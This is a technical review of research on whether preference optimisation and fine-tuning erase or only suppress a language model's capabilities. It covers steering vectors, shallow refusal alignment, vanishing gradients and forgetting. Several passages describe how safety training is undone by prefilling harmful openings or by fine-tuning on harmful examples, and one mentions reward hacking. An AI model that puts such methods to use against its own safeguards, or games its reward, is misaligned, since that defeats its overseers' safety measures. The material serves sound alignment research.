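A gate that switches knowledge off can be simpler than a filter. It can work like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour without changing its weights. If fine-tuning does little more than add such a vector, the model keeps everything it had stored. The offset in GPT-2 works roughly like this.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a low-rank adapter on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B, using supervised examples of behaviours such as always choosing the risky option or always choosing the safe one. They recorded what the adapter added to the activations at 40 token positions, half in training text and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For most tasks, the 40 vectors lay almost exactly along one line. Steering vectors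 trained from scratch did as well as the adapters or better, except on tasks with a hidden trigger, where every method generalised poorly.

The result is limited because an adapter on one layer has fewer ways to change a network than ordinary fine-tuning does, and on two of the tasks, adapters on all layers failed to generalise in the way the researchers were studying. The vectors were also parallel but not necessarily equal in length. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, explains that length matters because a rank-one update **ba**ᵀ always adds the direction **b**, but in an amount **a**ᵀ**z** that depends on the input **z**. The update can therefore act as a constant offset or as a filter like the one in the safety study.

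For preference optimisation, the boldest claim comes from Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*. They start from the last step of a language model, where each possible next token y gets a score equal to the dot product of the final hidden state **h** and the token's output vector **e**_y. For a preferred token y₊ and a rejected token y₋, the normalising terms cancel:

$$\log\pi(y_+\mid x)-\log\pi(y_-\mid x)=\mathbf{h}(x)\cdot(\mathbf{e}_{y_+}-\mathbf{e}_{y_-})$$

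The DPO gradient therefore pushes the hidden state along **e**_{y₊} − **e**_{y₋}. As *MetaSteer* (2026) makes explicit, the equation covers a single next token after the same prompt, and the direction is fixed only for a fixed pair of tokens. Raina and colleagues infer that DPO works by adding one shared vector on every prompt, but different pairs push in different directions, and whether these add up to one shared vector has to be tested experimentally.

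One experiment suggests that gradients largely switch knowledge off rather than rewrite it. Researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on two preference datasets, then measured how its final hidden state had moved on each new prompt. Most of these shifts had a cosine similarity in the high 0.9s with the average shift. Subtracting the average shift made the model behave almost as it had before DPO.

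This evidence is less decisive than it sounds. The vector is the average difference between the two models' final states, so if the shifts are nearly parallel, subtracting it is bound to bring the states close to the original ones. The two tests are also largely the same, because the final state determines the next token, so restoring it restores the old behaviour whatever has happened in earlier layers.

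A constant vector added at the last layer would change each token's score by the same amount on every prompt. It would promote "Sorry" as much after a request for a cake recipe as after a request for a bomb, so selective refusal must depend on the part of the shift that varies between prompts. A cosine similarity of 0.97 allows that part to be a quarter as long as the shared part, which may be enough.

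Other work shows that the behaviour requires little intervention. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of several models and trained small controllers to adjust a few internal activations. The controllers had 256 to 16,384 trainable parameters and performed about as well as publicly released DPO models on three kinds of preference, though the controllers and DPO models differed in training data and computation. The study also measured which network components favoured or opposed the preferred response, and found that DPO often weakened the opposing ones without removing their effect.

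Such results show that a small gate would be enough, but not that training builds one. A steering vector also cannot reproduce everything fine-tuning can do. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) proves that the two can express different functions. Fine-tuning a block changes only what the block adds to the residual stream, whereas steering after the block acts on the whole sum.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) provides more direct evidence about the path that gradients take. The researchers wrote a steering direction into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. In some runs the original behaviour largely came back. Yet the edited weights moved only 0.4% of the way back to their old values on average, and never more than 2%, so gradient descent had not simply reversed the edit. Fine-tuning disturbed the edited direction 2.9 times as much as a random one,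 but almost none of that disturbance undid the edit. Here gradient descent worked around the edit instead of removing it, even though the edit opposed the behaviour that came back.

### How much lies in the choice of the next token

The last point in the network where training could add a gate is the output head, the matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score for each token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a chat model's training the head alone could reproduce. They froze every layer of the pretrained Llama 2 models except the head, then trained the head to imitate the output probabilities of Meta's chat versions. They call what the head can learn superficial knowledge because it can restyle the output but cannot change how the model processes the text.

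| Test | 7B: pretrained | New head only | Chat model | 13B: pretrained | New head only | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Unsafe answers to harmful questions | 66% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| School maths problems solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |

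The new head reproduced all of the measured improvement in toxicity and safety. On average, it reproduced 58% of the gain in maths and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. It matched the chat model best in the first ten or so tokens of a reply, where the two original models differed most. In one maths problem, it worked step by step as the chat model does, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

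Every layer that could have held toxic or dangerous knowledge was unchanged from pretraining, yet the model scored zero on both tests. So a model can behave well on such tests even if none of its knowledge has been deleted. The pretrained model's final state must also have contained enough information to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because the head receives no other input.

But "superficial" may understate the change. The smaller model's head has about 131 million weights, far more than the controllers and steering vectors need, and Meta also trained weights outside the head. The experiment shows that an easy solution was available to gradient descent, but it doesn't show how much of that solution the chat models use.

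### Late wrappers, early offsets and supervised training

The studies disagree about which layers suppress a capability. Wrappers appeared in the second half of small networks, the safety filter in the last blocks, and the shared DPO vector at the final layer. But in GPT-2, small changes to value vectors in many earlier layers produced the offset that reached the toxic neurons.

The disagreement comes partly from where researchers looked. The safety study concentrated on the last two blocks because the separation was strongest there, Raina and colleagues measured the final state, and the output-head experiment allowed changes only in the output head. A shift that builds up over many layers would also be largest near the end. But such a shift cannot explain the wrappers, because removing a handful of neurons undid them, and that would not undo a change spread thinly over the network. The counting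 task may have needed only a compact addition, whereas toxic language depends on many neurons at once.

A more basic problem with the toy model is that it assumes the input **h** never changes. In GPT-2, DPO closed the gate by shifting this input through other neurons' value vectors, which hold knowledge of their own. A network has no fixed division between gates and knowledge. The same change can slightly rewrite one piece of knowledge and switch off another later in the network, so the gating view makes a definite prediction only about a specified piece of knowledge.

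Much of the evidence comes from supervised training, including the wrappers and the single-layer adapters. The safety study is the most useful exception. It compared supervised training with DPO on the same task and found that DPO produced the same kind of filter, but a stronger one. Gating therefore looks like a common result of gradient-based fine-tuning, which makes it relevant to preference optimisation. But this evidence gives no reason to expect preference optimisation to preserve old capabilities more than supervised training does.

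A closed gate may also protect the knowledge behind it only partly. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, the behaviour disappeared early, as it would if a gate had closed, but the unused grammar rules still decayed after much longer training. Real gates seldom close completely on every input, and other tasks also use the weights behind them.

The toy model suggests a more direct test than any of these. If training changes gates more than knowledge because gates are easier to change, then freezing them or greatly lowering their learning rate should make training erase more of the knowledge, and the behaviour should take longer to relearn.

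## The view that nothing in training asks for deletion

A closed gate weakens the gradient on the knowledge behind it. A more general argument applies with or without a gate. Preference optimisation scores only what a model writes. If erasing a computation that no longer affects the text leaves the output probabilities unchanged on every training prompt, the loss doesn't change either, so gradient descent pushes neither towards the erasure nor away from it.

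Weight decay does shrink idle weights, but very slowly. At a learning rate of 0.000001 and a decay setting of 0.1, it multiplies each weight by 1 − 10⁻⁷ at every step, so an idle weight would take about 7 million steps to halve.

Suppressed behaviour is seldom idle in this strict sense, because a model that usually refuses still complies now and then. The argument therefore depends on how weak the remaining signal is. It may be weak at later tokens of a response, late in training, and on prompts unlike the training prompts.

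### Why later tokens may get no signal

The first few tokens of a response often determine whether it will be harmful, even though a harmful answer can run to hundreds of tokens. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) derives how this affects the gradient. Each complete response has a harm score between 0 and 1, and training lowers the average harm subject to a KL penalty. Let h_t be the expected harm of a response given its first t tokens. It is low after the opening "Sorry" and high after "Sure".

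Policy-gradient methods use the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Harm}\cdot\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. Each gradient on the right is a score function, the direction in the weights that makes token y_t more likely. Young splits the harm of a response into its overall average plus the changes h_t − h_{t−1} that successive tokens make to the expectation. For a given token, the changes made by earlier tokens drop out, because they are already fixed and the score function averages to zero. The changes made by later tokens also average to zero. Only the change made by the token itself remains:

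$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance measures how expected harm and the score function vary together across the possible choices of y_t. If expected harm is the same for every choice, the covariance is zero and the position adds nothing to the gradient. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the last position that can still affect the outcome, and every token after it contributes exactly zero to the gradient.

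Take a response of two tokens. The model opens with "Sure" with probability p = 0.4 and with "Sorry" otherwise. Responses that open with "Sure" have a harm of 1 and the others have a harm of 0. Let z be the log-odds of "Sure". The score function for z is 1 − p when the model writes "Sure" and −p when it writes "Sorry", so the covariance is

$$p\cdot 1\cdot(1-p)+(1-p)\cdot 0\cdot(-p)=p(1-p)=0.24$$

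Suppose that after "Sure" the model writes "here" with probability 0.7 and "first" with probability 0.3. The harm is 1 either way, and the score function is 0.3 for "here" and −0.7 for "first". The covariance is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Training makes "Sure" less likely but doesn't change what the model would write after it.

### The first few tokens of a refusal

Chat models fit this pattern well. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful instructions. Llama's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. On harmful answers written by another model, the pretrained and chat versions' next-token probabilities diverged much more at the first few tokens than later on.

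Whether a model refuses depends mostly on the opening words of its response. When Qi and colleagues forced the pretrained models to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma. Pretraining had already taught the models how to continue a refusal, so safety training could succeed just by making them likely to start one.

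Forcing the chat models to begin with part of a harmful answer raised the share of harmful outputs from near zero to over 50%. In another test, fine-tuning Llama's chat model on 100 harmful examples raised that share from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. The pretrained model had complied with most such requests, so fine-tuning seems to have recovered this behaviour rather than taught it. The chat models had been through both SFT and preference optimisation, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

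Qi and colleagues suggest that RLHF produces this result because it scores the model's own responses. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for what it would write next. In Young's explanation, by contrast, the later tokens would not affect the harm even if the model reached them often.

Young's signal of zero is exact only if a response that begins badly is always scored as harmful, which depends on the model as well as the scoring. Suppose that after "Sure" the model turns back to a refusal once in a thousand times, and that such responses count as harmless. The signal for turning back is then 0.4 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.0004, which is 600 times weaker than the signal at the first token but not zero.

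The difference matters because Young concludes that shallow training is optimal under the standard objective. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the exact RLHF optimum would raise the chance of turning back from one in a thousand to about 96%, by the formula for π\*. That policy would be safe well past its first few tokens. Young does derive an equilibrium in which the divergence at each position shrinks with that token's influence on harm, but the derivation assumes that the push against harm is weak relative to the KL penalty, and at β = 0.1 the push is ten times as strong as the penalty. It seems more likely that the objective favours turning back, but so weakly at the later tokens that training ends before the model learns to do it.

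### Shared weights carry changes to later tokens

Young's equilibrium result also treats each position as having its own parameters. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so training on the first token also changes the probabilities of later ones. Young concludes in an appendix that these later probabilities will change, but in ways uncorrelated with harm. If so, a safety-trained model should differ from its base model late in a response, yet be no better at abandoning a harmful answer it has started.

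Measurements in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) fit the first half of the prediction. The KL divergence between the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at early tokens to about 0.5 at later ones, still well above zero.

The second half of the view, that models don't learn to turn back, has less support. In Young's proof, the harm is constant beyond the horizon, and a constant has zero covariance with anything. The covariance would be zero even for a change that made late refusals very common, so the proof cannot show that models don't learn to turn back.

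Another experiment by Bach and colleagues suggests that the late changes do carry some information about safety. They ran the pretrained and chat models side by side and, at each step, penalised the tokens that the pretrained model favoured more, which exaggerated the difference between the two. When they supplied the first four tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model gave a harmful response 47.5% of the time without the penalty and 0.2% with it. If the late differences had nothing to do with harm, exaggerating them should not have helped this much. Scores on most general tests barely changed, but the penalty raised the divergence on harmful prompts to as much as 10, so disrupted text may account for part of the drop in harmful responses.

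Bach and colleagues attribute shallow training to gradients that weaken at later tokens because those tokens depend on longer chains of computation. This is hard to reconcile with pretraining, which uses the same token-by-token loss and teaches models to predict late tokens well.

### Whether DPO reaches the later tokens

Young presents the analysis as covering DPO too, but the covariance formula describes training on the model's own samples. DPO uses stored responses, and its gradient includes a term for every token of the rejected one:

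$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{r,t}\mid x,\,y_{r,<t})$$

DPO therefore pushes down on the later tokens of a harmful answer even when its opening has already settled the matter.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a different reason why the push on later tokens might be small, and theirs covers both SFT and DPO. They assume that after some number of tokens, the pretrained model gives each token that actually comes next a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is tiny. They call this autoregressive consistency. The softmax function turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens, called logits, into probabilities. When one token is almost certain, small changes in the logits barely alter the probabilities. If C limits how strongly the logits react to the weights, then at those late positions

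$$\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t})\rVert<C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

The first gradient step therefore mostly changes the early tokens and leaves the late ones nearly as certain as before. Lyu and colleagues prove by induction that the same holds for later steps if the learning rate is low enough.

Lyu and colleagues' measurements do not satisfy the assumption. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that pretrained Llama models gave to each next token. This probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. They call this a "soft" version of consistency, and argue that 0.5 is high when several wordings could express the same idea. But SFT and DPO train on exact tokens, so having synonyms does not make the gradient small. At a probability of 0.5, ε is also 0.5 and the bound becomes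 C. The softmax function can never pass on more than half of C, so the bound no longer excludes anything.

An average of 0.5 may include many near-certain tokens, such as the ends of words and set phrases, alongside a few open choices. The theorem could apply to the near-certain tokens, but the open choices, which are more likely to affect the content, would still receive a substantial gradient.

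The limit on the learning rate also keeps the weights from moving far over the whole run. If early tokens are about as sensitive to the weights as late ones, a run short enough for the theorem to guarantee that late probabilities change by less than 0.01 could change early ones by at most about 0.07. Turning compliance into refusal takes a much larger change. The mechanism is plausible, but the theorem does not establish it for realistic training.

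### Success ends the pressure

Even at the token that settles the outcome, the signal fades as training succeeds. In the two-token example it is 0.24 when the model writes "Sure" 40% of the time, and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 when it does so 1% of the time. If gradient flow acts on the log-odds z alone, the probability falls at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-p^2(1-p)^2$$

Lowering p from 40% to 20% takes about 5 units of time. Lowering it from 1% to 0.5% takes about 100, and from 0.01% to 0.005% about 10,000.

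Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a version of this for any bounded reward. For rewards between −1 and 1,

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V(x)\rVert\le 6\,L\,\gamma(x)\,\big(\mathrm{STD}[r]\big)^{2/3}$$

Here V(x) is the expected reward on prompt x, L is the length of the response, γ(x) measures how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights, and STD[r] is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses. When nearly all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the gradient for that prompt is close to zero, whether that reward is high or low. PPO has the same weakness.

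Razin and colleagues studied prompts on which a model does uniformly badly. In three of seven text-generation datasets, many prompts had low and nearly identical rewards, which reinforcement learning barely improved. Adam did not help, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and leaves these prompts with a negligible share of it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not lose its signal in this way. On some datasets, a short SFT stage on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after SFT on all of them. The gradient also vanishes when suppression succeeds, because the rewards are again nearly identical, although high instead of low.

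In practice, the training signal also becomes intermittent as harmful responses become rarer. GRPO compares responses in groups, and a group whose responses all earn the same reward provides no signal. If a model gives a harmful response 1% of the time, a group of 16 responses has about a 15% chance of containing one. If the rate falls to 0.01%, that chance falls to about 0.16%.

DPO does not need the policy to produce the bad response, so its gradient lasts longer than reinforcement learning's. Each pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−βm), where m is the margin s(y_c) − s(y_r) from the DPO loss. In the two-token example, lowering "Sure" from 40% to 1% gives a margin of only 4.2. With β = 0.1, this reduces the weight from 0.50 to 0.40, while the reinforcement-learning signal loses 96% of its strength.

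But margins add up over long responses. At a margin of 50, the weight is σ(−5), or 0.0067, 75 times smaller than at the start. Spread evenly over a rejected response of 500 tokens, that margin requires each token to become only about 10% less likely. DPO can therefore nearly stop updating on a pair before any single step in the rejected response has become improbable.

### Prompts that training never uses

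Some behaviour never comes up in training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that a reward function evaluates only what the model's exploration reaches. If a model becomes abusive only in a kind of conversation missing from the training prompts, no reward directly discourages the abuse.

Behaviour that never earns a reward or a penalty can still change, because training on other prompts changes weights that the behaviour also uses. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with small models trained from scratch on a puzzle game. In one of the game's nine test rules, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The best policy is to try the key and switch to the hammer after repeated failures. The researchers controlled how often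 the pretraining games showed that switch, then applied a version of GRPO without a KL penalty.

When the switch had appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Training also cut the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues attribute the decline to continued rewards for the key. A rare behaviour can therefore become rarer simply because training rewards other behaviours.

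Whether training reaches a behaviour also depends on how long the training lasts. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned with the shorter training.

In one run, however, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Training on the other rules had taught it to switch tools in general. A refusal learned on some prompts could spread to others in the same way, which would explain how preference optimisation suppresses behaviour that its prompts never elicit. But the experiment gives no reason to expect the knowledge behind the refused answer to disappear as the refusal spreads.

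Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. These measurements concern how often a trait appears, so they alone would not show what happens to the mechanism behind a trait that has stopped appearing.

### Training a model to turn back

If later tokens get too little signal, developers can add some. Young proposes a recovery penalty, which places the model partway through a harmful response and charges it for failing to turn back. The extra cost is

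$$\mu\,\sum_t\gamma^{\,t-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim Q}\big[1-\pi_\theta(y_t\in R\mid y_{<t})\big]$$

where Q is a collection of partial harmful responses and R is a set of tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry". The number μ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ, which is at most 1, reduces it at later positions. Beyond the harm horizon, the best policy turns back with probability

$$\pi^*(R\mid y_{<t})=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\mu\gamma^{\,t-1}\right)$$

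where p₀ is the base model's probability of doing so. If p₀ is 1%, μ is 5 and γ is 1, the model turns back 60% of the time at every position. With γ at 0.9, the figure is only about 2% by the twentieth token. A base model that would turn back once in a million times needs a penalty of about 13.8 to reach even odds.

Young's case for the penalty is purely theoretical, but experiments support a similar remedy. Qi and colleagues trained models on responses that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. Lyu and colleagues applied this method to the chat version of Llama 2, training it with harmful openings of 50 tokens. Given 25 tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced a harmful response 4% of the time, compared with 75% after training on ordinary refusals. The protection was weaker at 100 tokens, twice the length used in training, where the rates were 21% and 84%.

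A penalty of this kind makes sense only if turning back reduces harm, which means that the opening had not fully determined the outcome. The penalty also rewards refusal, but a model could turn back every time and still retain all the information needed to finish the answer. The remedy therefore adds suppression at more positions without creating any pressure to delete the capability.

### Why a missing signal does not protect a capability

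Updates made for other purposes still change the weights a capability uses, so the lack of a signal to delete it doesn't explain why it survives. Preference training made some models worse at mathematics, although nothing in the objective penalised mathematical skill. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, noise eroded the unused grammar rules. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can also differ widely in how much incidental damage they do.

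Some suppressed capabilities are protected because behaviour that developers want to keep depends on them. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still need the same chemistry to warn users which cleaning products not to mix. If the training data includes questions about mixing cleaning products, a change that damaged the chemistry would make those answers worse, and the gradient would counteract it. An ability with no harmless use would lack this protection and would survive only while the updates stayed small or a closed gate blocked them.

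## Does the model stay close to its starting point without the penalty?

Developers can drop the KL penalty by setting β to zero, and many now do. If the penalty preserves old capabilities, models trained without it should drift further from the reference model and lose more of those capabilities. The other three explanations predict little change. Weight updates stay small as long as the learning rate, the length of training and the source of the text stay the same. Training still closes gates before it changes the underlying knowledge much, and dropping the penalty adds no reward for deletion. Results from training without the penalty can therefore be evidence against the KL explanation, but they can't distinguish between the other three.

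Nearly all the evidence is about skills that training did not target, such as programming in a model trained on chemistry. It is direct evidence about accidental damage, but only indirect evidence about behaviour that training suppresses.

### Reinforcement learning without a penalty

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. For the language models, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They measured the language models' forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming, and the robot model's forgetting on opening and closing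 drawers.

A method can seem to preserve old skills because it has taught the model little. To avoid this, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared old-task scores at equal new-task accuracy. With reinforcement learning, the old scores stayed almost level as new-task accuracy rose. With SFT they fell, most sharply in maths, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones. Learning rates probably don't explain the gap, because the ranges overlapped (0.00001 to 0.00005 for reinforcement learning and 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT).

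The difference also showed up inside the networks. Shenfeld and colleagues fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to models with similar new-task accuracy and checked whether paragraphs that had similar activations in the starting model still did after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56.

### What predicts forgetting

To look for the cause, the researchers built a toy task with several correct answers for each picture. They pretrained a three-layer network on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. A label was correct if it and the digit were both even or both odd, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label, while SFT taught an arbitrary choice, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. They measured forgetting as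 the loss of accuracy on clothing.

Across hundreds of runs, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

where π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one. The curve had an R² of 0.96, meaning that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, where both quantities are harder to measure, R² was 0.71. Other measures did worse in the toy task:

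| Change measured | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the starting model's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the trained model's outputs (as in the RLHF penalty) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activation change | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

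Sparsity and rank had no predictive value, since the sparsity came from rounding and every method produced updates of full rank.

In these results, some runs moved the weights far with little forgetting, while others moved them slightly with a lot of forgetting. This fits poorly with the view that updates are too small to erase much, but doesn't refute it. That view requires only that very small updates be harmless, which can be true even if size predicts damage poorly among larger ones.

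If KL divergence determines forgetting, SFT should cause little forgetting when its labels are close to what the model would already output. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated, for each image, the fully correct distribution of labels nearest to the starting model's, and trained on labels drawn from it. This "oracle" SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. Forgetting evidently depended more on what the network learned to output than on the training algorithm.

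### Why a model's own samples act as an anchor

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that might matter. It is on-policy, meaning that it trains on responses sampled from the model as it currently stands, and it pushes down on bad responses as well as up on good ones. A four-way comparison on the chemistry questions separated the two:

| Source of responses | Good and bad responses | Good responses only |
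|---|---|---|
| The current model | GRPO: little forgetting | 1–0 REINFORCE: little forgetting |
| Stored data from elsewhere | SimPO: more forgetting | SFT: more forgetting |

1–0 REINFORCE samples from the current model and imitates only the correct answers. SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, used correct answers from the SFT data and incorrect answers from another model. The two on-policy methods reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model, whether or not they used incorrect answers.

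The reason is easiest to see with a reward of 1 or 0. Let S be the set of responses that earn 1, and π(S) the probability that the current policy gives one of them. Discarding every other sample leaves the distribution

$$q(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(S)}\ \text{ for } y\in S,\qquad q(y)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

Any other distribution p that always earns the reward is further from π, because

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)-\log\pi(S)$$

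and the last term is the same for every p. The policy gradient points towards this nearest distribution:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]=\pi(S)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big]$$

Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with "I can't help with that" half the time and "Sorry, no" a fifth of the time, and complies otherwise. The nearest policy that always refuses uses these two refusals 71% and 29% of the time, and its divergence from the original model is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. If SFT instead teaches the model to always give a house-style refusal that originally had a probability of 0.001, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9.

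Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating such steps leads to the fully rewarded policy closest to the starting model. The proof assumes that the set of possible policies has a convenient geometry. This generally isn't true of neural networks, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the outcome.

Under the KL penalty, the best policy keeps the relative probabilities of the unwanted answers, whereas the distribution q gives them all a probability of zero. Sampling from the model therefore helps to explain why programming survives training on chemistry, but not why the knowledge behind a refused answer would survive. A theorem by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan limits how far reinforcement learning distorts an old behaviour, but it too assumes that the training target retains that behaviour.

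How close the model stays also depends on where it starts. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same toy task but pretrained the network on clothing alone. GRPO then taught it the digits but cut its accuracy on clothing from 88.7% to 16.7%. A network that has never seen digits has no good answers close to its current behaviour to reinforce, so it has to move further. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) similarly found in simulations that reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as the target moved away from what the policy already did.

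### Losses despite a penalty

InstructGPT lost skills even though its training included a KL penalty. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI reported that PPO training lowered scores on several public benchmarks, which it called an "alignment tax". Raising the penalty's coefficient, β, reduced the reward sharply and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD, two reading comprehension tests. Penalising distance from the original GPT-3, instead of from the model at the start of PPO, gave similar results.

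Mixing in further training on pretraining text worked better. It reduced the performance drops on every benchmark, and a suitable setting reversed them on DROP and SQuADv2 with little reduction in reward. But the main models trained this way still trailed GPT-3 on both tests and on translation.

When explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic output than GPT-3. The training data prioritised helpfulness to the user, so this isn't a clean case of failed suppression. It does show that a training run can damage reading comprehension, a useful ability, while leaving an unwanted one easy to elicit.

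Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, offer a reason why the penalty protects so little. It measures drift on the prompts of the current task, whereas forgetting is drift on the prompts of earlier ones. They prove that the loss of average reward on an old task is at most

$$B\,\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{old}}}$$

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum number of tokens in a response, and D̄_old is the average KL divergence per token on the old task's prompts. The guarantee is demanding. To rule out a loss of more than 5 percentage points on right-or-wrong questions with 100-token answers, D̄_old must be below 0.00005. Nothing measured on the new prompts can provide that guarantee unless the two sets of prompts are similar.

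This doesn't contradict the close fit Shenfeld and colleagues found with divergence on the new task. Drift on new prompts can be a good indicator of drift elsewhere even if penalising it doesn't work well, because training can satisfy the penalty on those prompts and still change the model's behaviour on others.

### Training with and without the penalty since 2025

DAPO and GSPO, two recent reinforcement-learning methods, omit the penalty to let models learn more. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) warn in *SAGE* that dropping it can lead to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward. Reward hacking can occur without forgetting, and vice versa.

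Chen, Razin and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They used GRPO to train four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles, both with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). They tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on, including two safety datasets. The two versions had a similar balance of gains and losses, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. That exception deserves some weight because instruction following is the closest of the three tasks to preference optimisation.

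Changing the source of the responses had a much larger effect. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on general knowledge, SFT on a larger model's answers lowered its performance on other tasks by an average of 38.5 percentage points, while GRPO caused no average loss. SFT on the model's own answers, regenerated at the start of each epoch (one pass through the data), also caused little or no forgetting.

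One of their results complicates the KL account. SFT on correct answers sampled once from the starting model caused severe forgetting, even though those answers came from the distribution q. This is probably because training fits the particular samples instead of the whole distribution. With at most five answers per prompt and two passes through them, a model can end up far from the distribution they came from. Drawing fresh samples during training corrects this.

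KL divergence also predicted forgetting less well in these experiments, with a correlation of 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27). When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on general knowledge, one kind of SFT produced a divergence of 39.3 and a loss of 34.6 points, while the other diverged more (48.4) but lost less (28.9 points). *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found a similar mismatch with another measure of drift. Two models had moved almost exactly the same distance, but the one trained by SFT retained 83% of its earlier performance, compared with 95% for the one trained by on-policy distillation.

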